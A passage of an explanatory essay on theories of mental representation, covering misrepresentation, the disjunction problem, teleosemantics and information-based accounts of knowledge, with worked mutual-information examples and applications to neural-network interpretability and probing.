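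Under this rule, however, no state can be false every time. Suppose an electrician crossed the wires last week, and the owner still runs to the greenhouse whenever the alarm rings. Most people would say the alarm has been wrong every night since. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici argues that mental states could be wrong in this way too. Some philosophers think that physical objects have no colours. If they are right, seeing a tomato as red is a mistake every time, even though the experience reliably follows how the tomato's surface reflects light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of her examples, in which someone thinks of heaviness as belonging to an object in itself, regardless of gravity. This person might reasonably but wrongly infer that something hard to lift on earth would be hard to lift on the moon. To explain the inference, we have to say their symbol means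 "heavy in itself", a property that nothing has.

### The disjunction problem

The rule also depends on someone choosing the external variable. Suppose a person sees 50 horses and 50 cows, and a symbol in their brain becomes active for all the horses and for the five cows they see in the dark. When the symbol is active, the animal is a horse 50 times out of 55, and 0.44 bits of uncertainty remain. When it is inactive, the animal is always a cow. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, so the symbol carries 0.76 bits about whether the animal is a horse.

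| Feature | Uncertainty about the feature | Information in the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| The animal is a horse | 1 bit | 0.76 bits |
| The animal is a horse or a cow in the dark | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |

"Horse or cow in the dark" is true of exactly the 55 animals that activate the symbol, so no uncertainty remains. The person has made five mistakes if the symbol means "horse", but none if it means "horse or cow in the dark". Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984. It is called the disjunction problem because a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B".

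This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A symbol X can't carry more than H(X) bits about anything, and it always carries that many about a complete list of the conditions that activate it. The highest-information rules of the previous section would therefore select the list over the horse unless something excluded it. Armstrong's penalty on long definitions would only delay that outcome, as it did for the variable built around the guard's mistakes.

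Random mistakes are easier to classify as mistakes. Suppose ten of the cows were in the dark and the symbol became active for a random five of them. It would still carry 0.76 bits about "horse" but only 0.74 about "horse or cow in the dark", so "horse" would be the better match. But mistakes usually have causes. If the five cows were the ones facing away, "horse or cow facing away in the dark" would again fit perfectly.

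The disjunction problem can arise without a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make somebody think of dogs. They haven't mistaken the question for a dog, but a causal theory still has to explain why their thought doesn't mean "dog or question about Fido".

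*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, raises the problem for researchers who study the insides of neural networks. Suppose a network has a pattern of activity that means "horse", and an image of a cow at night triggers it by mistake. A researcher looking for correlations might conclude that the pattern has several unrelated meanings. Steve adds that when we say an image classifier is wrong to label a raccoon as a cat, we are judging it by our own standard. The philosophers were trying to explain how a system could be wrong by its own standard.

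Under Armstrong's definition, the only standard for error is the observer's choice of x. An observer who chooses "horse" can count the five cows as errors, and the symbol predicts x less well once E includes the dark. There are no errors if the observer chooses "horse or cow in the dark" instead, and the definition doesn't favour either choice.

One reader of the dialogue suggested finding the system's own standard in its predictions. If we shine a torch on the animal and the person confidently expected to see a horse, they were wrong. If they expected either a brown coat or black and white patches, perhaps their symbol did mean "horse or cow in the dark". This is how we would normally find out what somebody thought, and it can be tested. But it moves the problem to the expectation, which is another internal state. Something has to make it an expectation of "a horse" rather than of "a horse,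 or a cow under a torch".

### Dretske's learning period and Fodor's laws

Dretske tried to allow for error by separating learning from later use. While someone is learning a symbol for horses, a teacher shows them horses and other animals in good light and corrects them until only horses activate it. This fixes the symbol's meaning, so it is a mistake if a cow activates it later. The theory still bases meaning on information, but only on the information the symbol carries during learning.

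Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on the right use, if they ever do. He also asked what would have happened if a cow had appeared in the dark on the last day of the lessons. It would have activated the symbol, so we could just as well say that the learner had learned "horse or cow in the dark". Mutual information can't distinguish the two. In lessons with 50 horses and 45 cows, all in daylight, the symbol carries 0.998 bits about "horse" and exactly as much about "horse or cow in the dark". A theory of where meaning comes from can't appeal to the teacher's intention that the symbol mean "horse", because an intention already has a meaning.

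Fodor's own solution compares laws of cause and effect. Horses activate the symbol, and so do cows in the dark, but the cows do so only because they look like horses. If horses stopped activating it, those cows would stop too. If the person got better night vision and the cows stopped activating it, horses still would. The dependence runs in one direction, so the symbol means "horse". Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a symbol means X if three conditions hold:

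1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. If anything else causes the symbol, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food made it salivate earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food.

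The theory gives the right answer for cows in the dark, but the second condition is very hard to satisfy. An electrode in the right place could activate the same neurons whether or not horses could, so the electrode's connection to those neurons does not depend on horses. If an electrode could activate almost any neurons, almost no brain state would satisfy the condition. The theory also has trouble with things that people can't tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once regarded as a single substance, jade. If either mineral stopped activating somebody's jade symbol, the other would too, so the dependence is not one-way.

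The most serious objection is that the theory doesn't explain why cows' effect on the symbol should depend on horses' effect on it. The natural answer is that the person mistakes the cow for a horse, but this is circular because it relies on the symbol's meaning, which the dependence was supposed to explain. Fodor keeps a lawful connection between symbol and world, but mutual information can't detect the asymmetric dependence. Two people's symbols could have the same joint distribution with the animals they meet and differ only in what would happen if one of the laws linking animals to symbols failed.

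### What a state is for

Teleological theories base their standard of correctness on functions. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, but it is failing to perform it. An internal state with a function involving horses can fail in a similar way. Most of these theories explain functions by history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for doing so. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because it did not help their owners survive.

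In 1986 Dretske moved to a theory of this kind, in which a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. Error is possible because a state can have this function without carrying the information. His test case was bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down towards water with little oxygen. If somebody holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up to their deaths, and Dretske hoped that this was "nature's way of making a mistake". But it is unclear what the internal magnets are for. They have failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

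Dretske tried to solve this problem by requiring that the creature can learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearby causes would match the state's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement seems to imply that inborn senses can't misrepresent anything. Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition.

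Ruth Millikan looks at how a system uses a signal, and distinguishes the signal's producer from the consumer that responds to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. In the past, diving helped them when danger was nearby and wasted energy when it wasn't. The splash therefore means that there is danger at that place and time. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same reasoning to a monkey's alarm call, whose truth condition depends on the behaviour of the monkeys that hear it.

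On this theory, a signal can have a meaning while carrying little information. Suppose danger is present 1% of the time, and beavers splash 90% of the time when it is present and 9% of the time when it isn't. About ten splashes in eleven are false alarms, and the signal carries only 0.026 bits of information about danger. A splash still means danger, provided that responding to it has saved enough beavers. The theory also gives the natural answer about the crossed wires, if we treat the owner as the consumer. Running to the greenhouse used to help because the alarm rang when there was an intruder, so a ring still means "intruder", and the alarm has been wrong every night since the electrician's visit. If the owner learns to run when the alarm is silent, silence may come to mean "intruder".

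Millikan's original theory relied on this correspondence between signal and world, and did not require the signal to carry information in Dretske's sense. In later work she argues that a representation produced in the normal way does carry information about its content, though in a less strict sense.

Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some of them enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the mutation only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's brain state means "no snorf here", even if a living kimu has never seen a snorf and would not recognise one. Pietroski says that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu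 would eagerly go and join them. Millikan accepts the implication. She thinks we have to distinguish what a state represents from the features that cause it. Otherwise, a tortoise could never represent food as nourishing, because nobody can see nourishment.

Karen Neander's theory makes information central again, and defines it in terms of causes. On her theory, natural selection favoured a visual system partly because it responded to red things by going into a certain state, so that state is supposed to carry the information that something red is present. The kimu then represent red, and a frog that snaps at flies represents something small, dark and moving rather than food, because its visual system can't respond to nourishment. A healthy frog that snaps at a small dark pellet therefore makes no mistake, but frogs with certain kinds of brain damage do make mistakes when they try to catch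 an experimenter's hand or their own legs.

Neander also has an answer to the problem of near and distant causes. A visual system responds to patterns of light in order to respond to objects, not the reverse, so she chooses the object as the content. Some critics doubt that this principle fits with the rest of her theory. Another objection is that the brain judges distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. A theory based on causes seems to exclude these cues, while a statistical measure of information would include them. Nicholas Shea's theory is more flexible because it combines functions with any relation that a system can exploit, including correlation.

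In most of these theories, functions depend on the past, which is controversial, as Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a random collision of particles produced an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" would talk to Davidson's friends and nobody would notice the difference. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on the standard theories his brain states have no functions and therefore no content. If his brain responds to chairs and faces as Davidson's did, however, his states predict chairs and faces from the first moment, so they would pass a mutual information test. Defenders of the historical theories usually reply that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong, just as people who had never heard of H₂O might have thought that water could be made of something else. Others,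 such as Bence Nanay, define functions without history, by whether something would contribute to the organism's survival and reproduction, but this definition has also attracted heavy criticism.

For a neural network, the history is its training. John suggests in the dialogue that researchers should ask both what a pattern of activity responds to and what training optimised it for. If training favoured the pattern because it detected horses, responding to a cow at night is an error, even if the pattern does so every time. A reader pointed out that if no cow at night appeared during training, nothing selected against responding to one, so the history fits "horse or cow in the dark" as well as it fits "horse". Dretske's learning period had the same weakness. The reader proposed using future selection instead, so that the response counts as an error if it will later be corrected. Another reader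 doubted that a network needs any part whose job is to detect horses, since it could recognise them perfectly by combining many detectors that each respond to an odd mixture of things.

### Santa Claus and prime numbers

The symbols so far have stood for things that are present in some environments and absent in others. Now let x be whether Santa Claus is in the room. He is absent in every environment, so H(x) is zero and no internal state can carry information about x. A child's symbol for Santa therefore scores zero, as does a rusted dial. Beliefs about whether 7 is prime also score zero, whether they are right or wrong, because 7 is prime in every environment and there is no uncertainty to reduce.

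Some mathematical symbols do carry information. If somebody picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, whether it is prime has an entropy of 0.81 bits, because 25 of the hundred are prime. A device whose light goes on exactly when the number is prime carries all 0.81 bits, so the light can be a symbol for the property of being prime. This works because the number varies. The device carries no information about the fact that there are infinitely many primes, because that fact is fixed.

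We could also measure information using a person's own uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether 7,919 is prime might give it a probability of one half, and learning the answer from a textbook would give them 1 bit. But this abandons ordinary probability theory, which gives a necessary truth a probability of 1. It also makes the information depend on what somebody believes, but a theory of meaning was supposed to explain belief.

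A reader of the dialogue suggested instead that a belief in Pythagoras's theorem is connected to the world through the expectations it produces. Someone who believes the theorem expects certain things to happen when they fold paper or write down a proof, and these expectations can be right or wrong. It is less clear that the belief is *about* folded paper, since two different theorems could lead to the same expectations about any paper a person will ever fold.

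According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of causal theories usually claim only that the right causal connection is enough for meaning, not that it is necessary. A symbol for addition might instead get its meaning from its relations to other symbols. This exception is reasonable for numbers, which nobody expects to cause anything, but it looks like an excuse for unicorns, which would be physical objects if they existed. Fodor could say that a law connects unicorns with thoughts of unicorns, even though no unicorn has ever caused such a thought. But laws connect kinds of thing, so this doesn't help with individuals such as Vulcan, a planet astronomers once thought orbited closer to the sun than Mercury.

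A better reply is that the symbol is built from grounded parts. "Unicorn" could combine "horse", "horn" and the relation "has", just as Harnad defined "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Each part carries information about things that exist, even though the combination describes something that doesn't. "Santa" could similarly mean a fat, jolly man who lives at the North Pole and delivers presents. But if the description gives the symbol its meaning, a child who thinks Santa is green and furry has a different symbol rather than a false belief about Santa.

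The reader who discussed Pythagoras's theorem suggested instead that "Santa" refers through a culture. On this view, the child who thinks Santa is green and furry is wrong because other people will say that Santa wears red. The story could have gone many ways, and a child's beliefs vary with how people tell it, so the mutual information can be high. How much the child gets right also matters. Another reader imagined a child who says that Santa lives in deserts, has a venomous stinger and is related to spiders. We would conclude that the child was describing a scorpion and had got the name wrong.

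If "Santa" referred to the story, that would explain how we can correct people about Santa, but "Santa exists" would be true, because the story exists. People who say that Santa doesn't exist are not denying that there is a story, and a child who leaves out a mince pie expects a man to eat it. Another reader's account fits the child better. Children learn that what adults tell them usually matches the world. Adults behave in much the same way whether Santa exists or they are all conspiring to pretend that he does, and the child infers the simpler explanation, that he exists. Mutual information measures how much information the child's symbol carries about what adults say. It doesn't measure how the child uses the symbol in a model of the world, which is what makes the symbol stand for a man.

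### Closed simulations

A mind could also be cut off from nearly everything. Armstrong (2015) considered the most extreme case in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, three years before he proposed his definition. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. Pablo (2022) traces the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. One could imagine finding the happiest possible state of mind, writing it as a program, and filling the universe with copies.

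Armstrong starts with a very crude example, a program with a counter called "My_happiness" that either keeps rising or stays at its maximum while the program repeats to itself, "I have ultimate happiness!" Only the label connects the counter with happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" exchanged meanings, the happiest possible universe would become the most miserable one without any change to the program. The counter also fails as a symbol of happiness under the definition Armstrong gave later. A counter that stays at its maximum carries no information about anything because it never varies, while one that rises steadily is an excellent symbol for how long the program has been running.

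Armstrong agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for meaning, but he disagreed about which processes have it. He compared Napoleon's mind during a battle with other processes that go through exactly the same steps, including one in a virtual reality and a "Boltzmann brain", which random motions of matter produce. Searle would separate the living brain from all the others. Armstrong separates the Boltzmann brain from the rest, because its symbols correspond to nothing around it and things it failed to predict will almost certainly destroy it at once. Mutual information supports him if we consider other ways the battle could have gone, because these would have changed Napoleon's thoughts but not the Boltzmann brain's.

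Armstrong suggests three signs that a program's symbols are grounded. First, the program should predict things reasonably well, though the standard is low. Someone who knows that people die in battles already understands something about battles. Second, its symbols should be related to one another richly enough that only one sensible interpretation fits. Third, an abstract symbol should behave appropriately. For example, a symbol for childhood nostalgia should become active when the agent sees a house like its childhood home. This third sign is better evidence if the programmers did not build it in.

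These tests make hedonium much larger than one might expect. If the happy state involves remembering an earlier happy moment, the program has to store and retrieve memories, because a line that only points to a definition of memory elsewhere would change its meaning if somebody changed that definition. Expectation is harder to include, because Armstrong thinks that an expectation should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, but if the program runs identically a trillion times, each expectation comes out the same way every time. If E contains those copies, the mutual information is therefore zero, as it was in the laboratory whose temperature never changed. The information can be high if E instead contains the moments within one run, since the program may have many expectations during that run, some right and some wrong.

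A closed simulation can contain its own surroundings, and symbols inside it can carry information about them. Suppose a program simulates a greenhouse, an intruder on half of all nights, and an alarm that is wrong 5% of the time. The simulated alarm carries 0.71 bits about the simulated intruder, as much as a real alarm would carry about a real intruder under the same conditions. Commenters on Armstrong's post extended this argument to the Boltzmann brain, saying that it reasons correctly about its own reality from the data it has. Armstrong did not accept that, but he agreed about simulations. If somebody is in a virtual reality and can never leave it or find evidence of it, he sees no reason to treat their symbols differently from ours.

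One commenter replied that a computer could then run the virtual reality inside itself and have grounded symbols without any contact with the outside world. Whether Armstrong's later definition allows this depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the simulated person, the simulated greenhouse is outside it, and the symbols are grounded. If the agent is the whole computer, there is nothing outside it for the symbols to predict.

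Even when the symbols are grounded, mutual information does not show that they are about intruders. The alarm and the intruder are both patterns in the computer's memory, and the same patterns could simulate a doorbell and a visitor. Changing the labels would leave every probability unchanged. Armstrong made the same objection to the happiness counter. He thinks such reinterpretations get harder as a simulation gets richer, because a second reading has to fit many more relations at once. He would probably not object to a universe of varied, extremely happy agents who explore, learn and interact, but he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for it.

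He noted that the reverse problem arises when an AI system predicts human behaviour by simulating people, who might then really suffer. We would then want "suffering" to be an empty label inside the prediction, but we would want the system using the prediction to understand what suffering is and avoid it.

Some philosophers deny that a mind needs surroundings for its experiences to have content. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that seeing a red apple has a content that comes from the experience alone, and that the experience depends only on what happens inside the person. Two people with identical experiences would then share this content even if one had never been near an apple. Dretske and others argue instead that what an experience is like depends partly on what it represents, and therefore on the person's surroundings.

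A commenter on Armstrong's post questioned whether the meaning of symbols has much to do with happiness, since an animal might be as happy as a person without any of the elaborate concepts that Armstrong wanted to ground. Armstrong replied that either hedonium has to be more complex than people expected, or happiness doesn't require a sophisticated agent. If it doesn't, a simulation might be full of pleasure even though its symbols refer to nothing.

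## Information that a system carries but does not use

An internal state can predict a feature of the world well without affecting what the system does. It still counts as a grounded symbol under Armstrong's definition, because an observer who knew the state could predict the feature. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, examined this problem in 2021 in a series of posts that includes *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*. He wanted a physical test that could detect knowledge accumulating in a region of space without his knowing in advance where the agents, computers or beliefs are. One candidate was the mutual information between the region and its surroundings.

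### A computer, its case and a rock

Flint imagines a computer inside a shipping container. The computer uses a camera to find an object and records the object's location in memory. We could repeat this many times with the object in different places, and measure the mutual information between the computer's final state and the object's position. The mutual information would rise whatever code the memory used, so we could detect the computer's knowledge without understanding the code.

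Light from the object reaches the camera, but it also falls on everything else in view of the object, including the computer's case. Each photon might excite an electron or break a chemical bond. After enough of these impacts, the exact physical state of the case will also have high mutual information with the object's position. By this measure, the case represents the object's position just as the computer does.

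Faint traces can add up. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the case has 100,000 spots that light can damage. When the object is on the left, half of the spots, scattered over the surface, each have a 51% chance of damage, and the others each have a 49% chance. When it is on the right, the chances are swapped. A single spot carries only 0.0003 bits about the object. But somebody who examined all the spots could tell which side the object was on with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error, so the case carries almost the full 1 bit.

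Flint's other counterexample is a rock. Knowing a variable's state leaves no uncertainty about it, so I(X;X) = H(X), and by this measure a rock has perfect information about itself. For the same reason, the measure can't detect a system learning about itself. Flint imagines a computer that uses an electron microscope to map the circuits of its own processor. If there are 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the circuit layout and the map file is blank, the computer's entropy is 1,000 bits. It is still 1,000 bits once the file contains a perfect map, because the circuits determine the file's contents. The computer's measured information about itself hasn't changed, although it has clearly learned something.

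Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. The information also has to be useful and accessible.

### Coarser measurements and uncertain priors

One reader replied that the information in the case depends on very fine measurements. If we count the damaged spots without noting which ones they are, we expect 50,000 whichever side the object is on, so the count carries no information. The information in the computer's memory survives coarse measurement because engineers build memory cells to be clearly in one state or the other. Another reader suggested that knowledge should survive small disturbances. Moving a ship by the width of a few atoms would not change the map its crew draws of a coastline, but moving a rock on the moon by the same amount would change the marks that light leaves on it.

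Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, questioned whether the case carries the information at all. Many other things in the container affect the photons, so an observer who is uncertain about them can't interpret the marks. Varma compared this to a one-time pad, a code that combines a message A with a random key B. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and let the coded message C be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Someone who sees C can recover A exactly if they know B, but learns nothing about A if they don't. An observer who assigns 95% probability to the correct value of B gets 0.71 bits about A. Varma accepted that the marks would count as accumulating knowledge for an observer who knew enough about the other influences, and gave photographic film as an example.

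We can put this uncertainty into Armstrong's set of environments, E. If the lighting and the rest of the contents vary a lot within E, the marks on the case will lose their correlation with the object's position, while the computer's memory should keep it. Both replies explain why the case is a worse symbol than the memory, but not why use matters. Suppose a second camera records the object on a disk that nothing ever reads. The recording stays correlated with the object's position under coarse measurement and changes in the lighting, but it affects what the computer does no more than the marks on the case do.

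Flint's next proposal had the same problem. He defined a digital abstraction layer as a way of grouping a system's physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. For example, we can group the arrangements of electrons in a memory cell into "high" and "low", and predict a computer's next step from these groups alone. He considered measuring information using only the groups, which would exclude the marks on the case. But a robot vacuum cleaner that just stores its sensor data would still score at least as well as one that turns the data into a model of its surroundings. By the data-processing inequality, a model calculated from the recordings can't carry more information about the world than the recordings do, and it usually carries less. Flint would be only mildly concerned if his vacuum cleaner stored its sensor data, but much more concerned if it had used the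 data to build sophisticated models of human psychology.

He had also hoped that this proposal would solve the problem of self-knowledge, but he gave up that claim when a reader pointed out that a system's detailed state determines its group. The mutual information between state and group is therefore just the entropy of the groups. Comparing one part of the computer with another works better, because the information the file carries about the circuits rises from zero to 1,000 bits during the scan. But whoever measures this has to know that the file is the right part to look at.

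### Choosing the internal variable

Armstrong's definition tests an internal variable X that somebody has already chosen. In 2019, he returned to the example of temperature to explain why it does not work to choose X by searching the agent for whatever has the highest mutual information with the external variable x.

A person's own sense of temperature may amount to little more than "it feels rather hot in here". A superintelligence with access to everything that reaches the person's senses could estimate the temperature much better, perhaps from how people are dressed or how fast some butter is melting. Its estimate is a function of the person's internal state, so we could call it a variable within the person. If we chose the internal variable X by its correlation with temperature, we would choose this estimate and conclude that people are excellent thermometers. Armstrong thinks a superintelligence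 with access only to the person's short-term memory or conscious states could probably still improve on any estimate the person naturally has.

Suppose a person's nerves carry three signals as reliable as the thermostat's three thermometers, but the person's feeling follows only one of them. The feeling carries 0.71 bits about whether the room is warm, while an outsider who took the majority of the three signals would get 0.94 bits. The person has all the signals needed for the better estimate, but nothing in the person combines them.

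We therefore need some other reason for choosing the internal variable X. In a computer program, Armstrong suggests looking at variables that the programmers named. In a person, we could find out which parts of the brain become active when somebody asks "Are you feeling hot?" and which correspond to the answer "yes". The answer itself is not the variable, unless we are studying speech, but we can use what we know about how people answer. If we train someone to estimate temperatures and write them down, we have good reason to think they have acquired a more accurate internal variable. It is less clear whether an untrained person who gives an estimate already had such a variable or constructed it when asked. Unconscious feelings are harder still, because someone might have an accurate gut instinct about whom to trust but rarely act on it. Armstrong isn't sure whether to treat this instinct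 as the person's symbol for trustworthiness or only as an input to a less accurate conscious judgement.

Armstrong's warning against choosing a variable for its correlation therefore applies to X as much as to x.

The same limit applies to probing, a common way of studying neural networks. Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict a feature from a network's internal activations. Training searches for whatever function of the activations best predicts the feature, so a successful probe, like the superintelligence, shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the network itself puts it together.

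### Conditions on use

One reader of Flint's post proposed treating mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and building more demanding kinds on top of it. Information would be accessible relative to a goal if gaining it made the system better at achieving that goal. If an event rearranges a few cells in a sleeping person without the person noticing, the person carries information about the event but can't use it for anything. Flint liked the simplicity of this approach but replied that it would require defining a goal.

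Two philosophers have written down conditions of this kind for neural networks. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts with a network performing a task. Each input produces an activation vector, which is a list of numbers at some point inside the network, and the pattern of activations is the set of these vectors for all the inputs in the task. The pattern represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

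1. **Information.** The pattern bears information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses this information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the activation vector from a particular input to misrepresent the property.

Harding calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

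Researchers apply the information criterion by training a probe to predict a property from the system's activations on some of the inputs, then testing it on the rest. The probe's expected loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. For example, if singular and plural subjects are equally common, the initial uncertainty about which one a sentence has is 1 bit. If the probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

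Under Harding's use criterion, a system uses information in its activations if removing that information, and changing nothing else about them, would make its performance worse. Removing only that information is difficult in practice because researchers don't know how the rest of the network reads it, and the same activations may carry information about other properties.

Harding includes the misrepresentation criterion to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires an internal state that can stand for "verb" even when the word is a noun. For Harding, such a state is incorrect because it leads the rest of the system to process the word as a verb, which usually makes the system worse at its task.

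Yetman proposes four conditions. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

1. **Information.** R carries information about z.
2. **Exploitability.** S can exploit that information.
3. **Behaviour.** S's exploiting the information enables S's robust z-related behaviour.
4. **Role.** R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

The information condition is easy to meet, since any mutual information above zero is enough. Exploitability requires that the system can adjust its behaviour to R in a way that fits what R is about. In Yetman's example, someone who could use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit its information about the streets. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in the circumstances, including changes that never happen. R has a mechanistic role if it helps cause the behaviour. Yetman claims that the four conditions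 are jointly sufficient, but takes no position on whether they are necessary.

### Yetman's objections to Harding

Yetman regards the two accounts as largely complementary, but he objects to making representation relative to a task, because a representation that counts as one only for a particular task explains less. A person's map of Toronto, for example, helps explain how they get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two parts of the city.

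Yetman also rejects Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, because accurate representations can lead to failure and inaccurate ones to success. A driver who orients an accurate map the wrong way will reliably get lost. If a map shows only the highways correctly, a driver who uses only highways will do as well as one with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that how a system uses a representation matters as much as whether the representation is correct, so a test for representation need not mention misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria for when a language model has beliefs, also treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

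Yetman's examples show that errors in a map and errors in driving can occur separately. But Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Both maps could misrepresent the streets, and one does, so neither is a case of representation without the possibility of error.

Dropping the criterion also removes a standard of correctness. The greenhouse alarm with crossed wires was wrong every night, but neither its mutual information nor Yetman's conditions reveal this. If the owner runs to the greenhouse whenever the alarm rings, the alarm carries information about intruders and reliably affects what the owner does about them. Harding can say that a ring is incorrect because it leads the owner to treat an empty greenhouse as one with an intruder, which makes the owner worse at the task of catching burglars. Without the task, the account is more general but needs another standard. Harding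 stipulates her own standard and deliberately sets aside whether a network has any task independent of human interpretation, and with it the grounding problem.

### The case and the ink

We can apply both accounts to Flint's computer if we suppose that it points to the object after finding it. We can compare it with Yetman's map, which carries information about the streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. For the map, we have to treat the driver and the map together as the system.

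| State and feature | Information | Can the system exploit it? | Does the system use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's memory: location of the object | yes | yes | yes |
| Marks on the case: location of the object | yes | no | no |
| Map: layout of the streets | yes | yes | yes |
| Map: ink at the factory | yes | perhaps | no |

A probe with access to every spot on the case could learn to read the object's position, so the marks pass Harding's test for information. They fail the test for use because polishing the case would not change where the computer points. They also fail three of Yetman's conditions because the computer can't adjust its behaviour to them. A driver, by contrast, could examine the map's ink and learn something about the factory, but Yetman says the map does not represent the ink because the driver does nothing related to it. If the driver were trying to find out whether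 the map was a forgery, the map might represent the ink.

These conditions depend heavily on what counts as "z-related behaviour". The ink has a causal role in navigation, since nobody could read the map without it. It fails the conditions only because navigating isn't behaviour related to what the factory had in stock. When the computer points to the object, its behaviour is related to both the object and the pattern of light in the camera. If both count, the memory represents both, and the conditions don't solve the problem of near and distant causes. Yetman says he is neutral about whether language models represent features of text or of the wider world.

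In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint also tried to define knowledge by its use. Suppose a computer driving a go-kart has planned for a right turn, and we suddenly replace the turn with a left one. The go-kart will handle the left turn worse than if it had been approaching one all along. Flint suggests that this loss of performance reveals what the computer knew about the track. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do equally well either way, even if it carried a recorder full of sensor data. The test therefore correctly does not count unused recordings as knowledge.

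However, requiring that information be used gives the wrong answer when a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge. A reader replied that the same could be said of the data recorder, since somebody could retrieve the recordings, and distinguished how much knowledge an object contains from how easily a particular agent can extract it. Another reader proposed defining knowledge relative to an agent, so that a map is knowledge for a navigator who could steer by it, even if the map is not on board. On this view, 10,000 hours of video of the coast would be less accessible than a map, because the navigator would have to watch it all first. The sunken map doesn't refute Yetman's account, because a state could still represent something without meeting his conditions, but it shows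 that those conditions can't be used to rule out every unused state.

### Information that helps a system survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) also break the correlation between a system and its environment, but they measure the effect on the system's survival. They use "syntactic information" for any statistical correlation between the system and its environment, and "semantic information" for the part that is causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence.

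Suppose the system starts in state x and the environment in state y, with joint distribution p(x,y). The method has three steps:

1. Let both run for a chosen period and measure the system's "viability" at the end.
2. Start again from p(x)p(y), in which every state is as common as before but the correlation has gone. The fall in viability is the value of the information.
3. Try scrambling only part of the correlation, by merging states of the environment so that the system no longer distinguishes them. Find the merger that leaves the least mutual information without changing the viability. The mutual information that remains is the amount of semantic information.

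If we moved rocks to different fields, they would be no more likely to crumble within a year, so their information about their surroundings has very little value. The same is true of hurricanes over an hour, provided we move them to places with an equally warm ocean and cool atmosphere. But birds that remember where they hid food in a forest would be more likely to die if we moved them to other forests. The measure depends only on the survival of the system and so, unlike mutual information, is not symmetric. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients has semantic information about the liquid around it, but the liquid has none about the bacterium.

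Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's state at the end of the period. Far more arrangements of an organism's atoms leave it dead than alive, so an organism with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. They acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. A simpler measure is the probability that the system is in one of its viable states, but scientists often can't say exactly which states those are.

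In their computer model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows where. Its initial information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent eats any food that is at most one place away, so it can eat at once if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4. Distinguishing between these three places makes no difference to its survival, and we can merge them. That leaves three possibilities, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and

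−(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits.

About 59% of the agent's information is therefore semantic, and the other 0.95 bits are meaningless by this measure.

### Is survival the right goal for an artificial agent?

Suppose a robot guards a greenhouse. Its charger is in one of four rooms, two upstairs and two downstairs, and the robot has time to search both rooms on one floor before its battery runs out. Its memory stores 2 bits for the charger's room and 1 bit for whether there is an intruder in the greenhouse. The four rooms are equally likely, an intruder is as likely to be present as absent, and the charger's location is independent of whether there is an intruder. We can measure viability as the chance that the robot reaches its charger.

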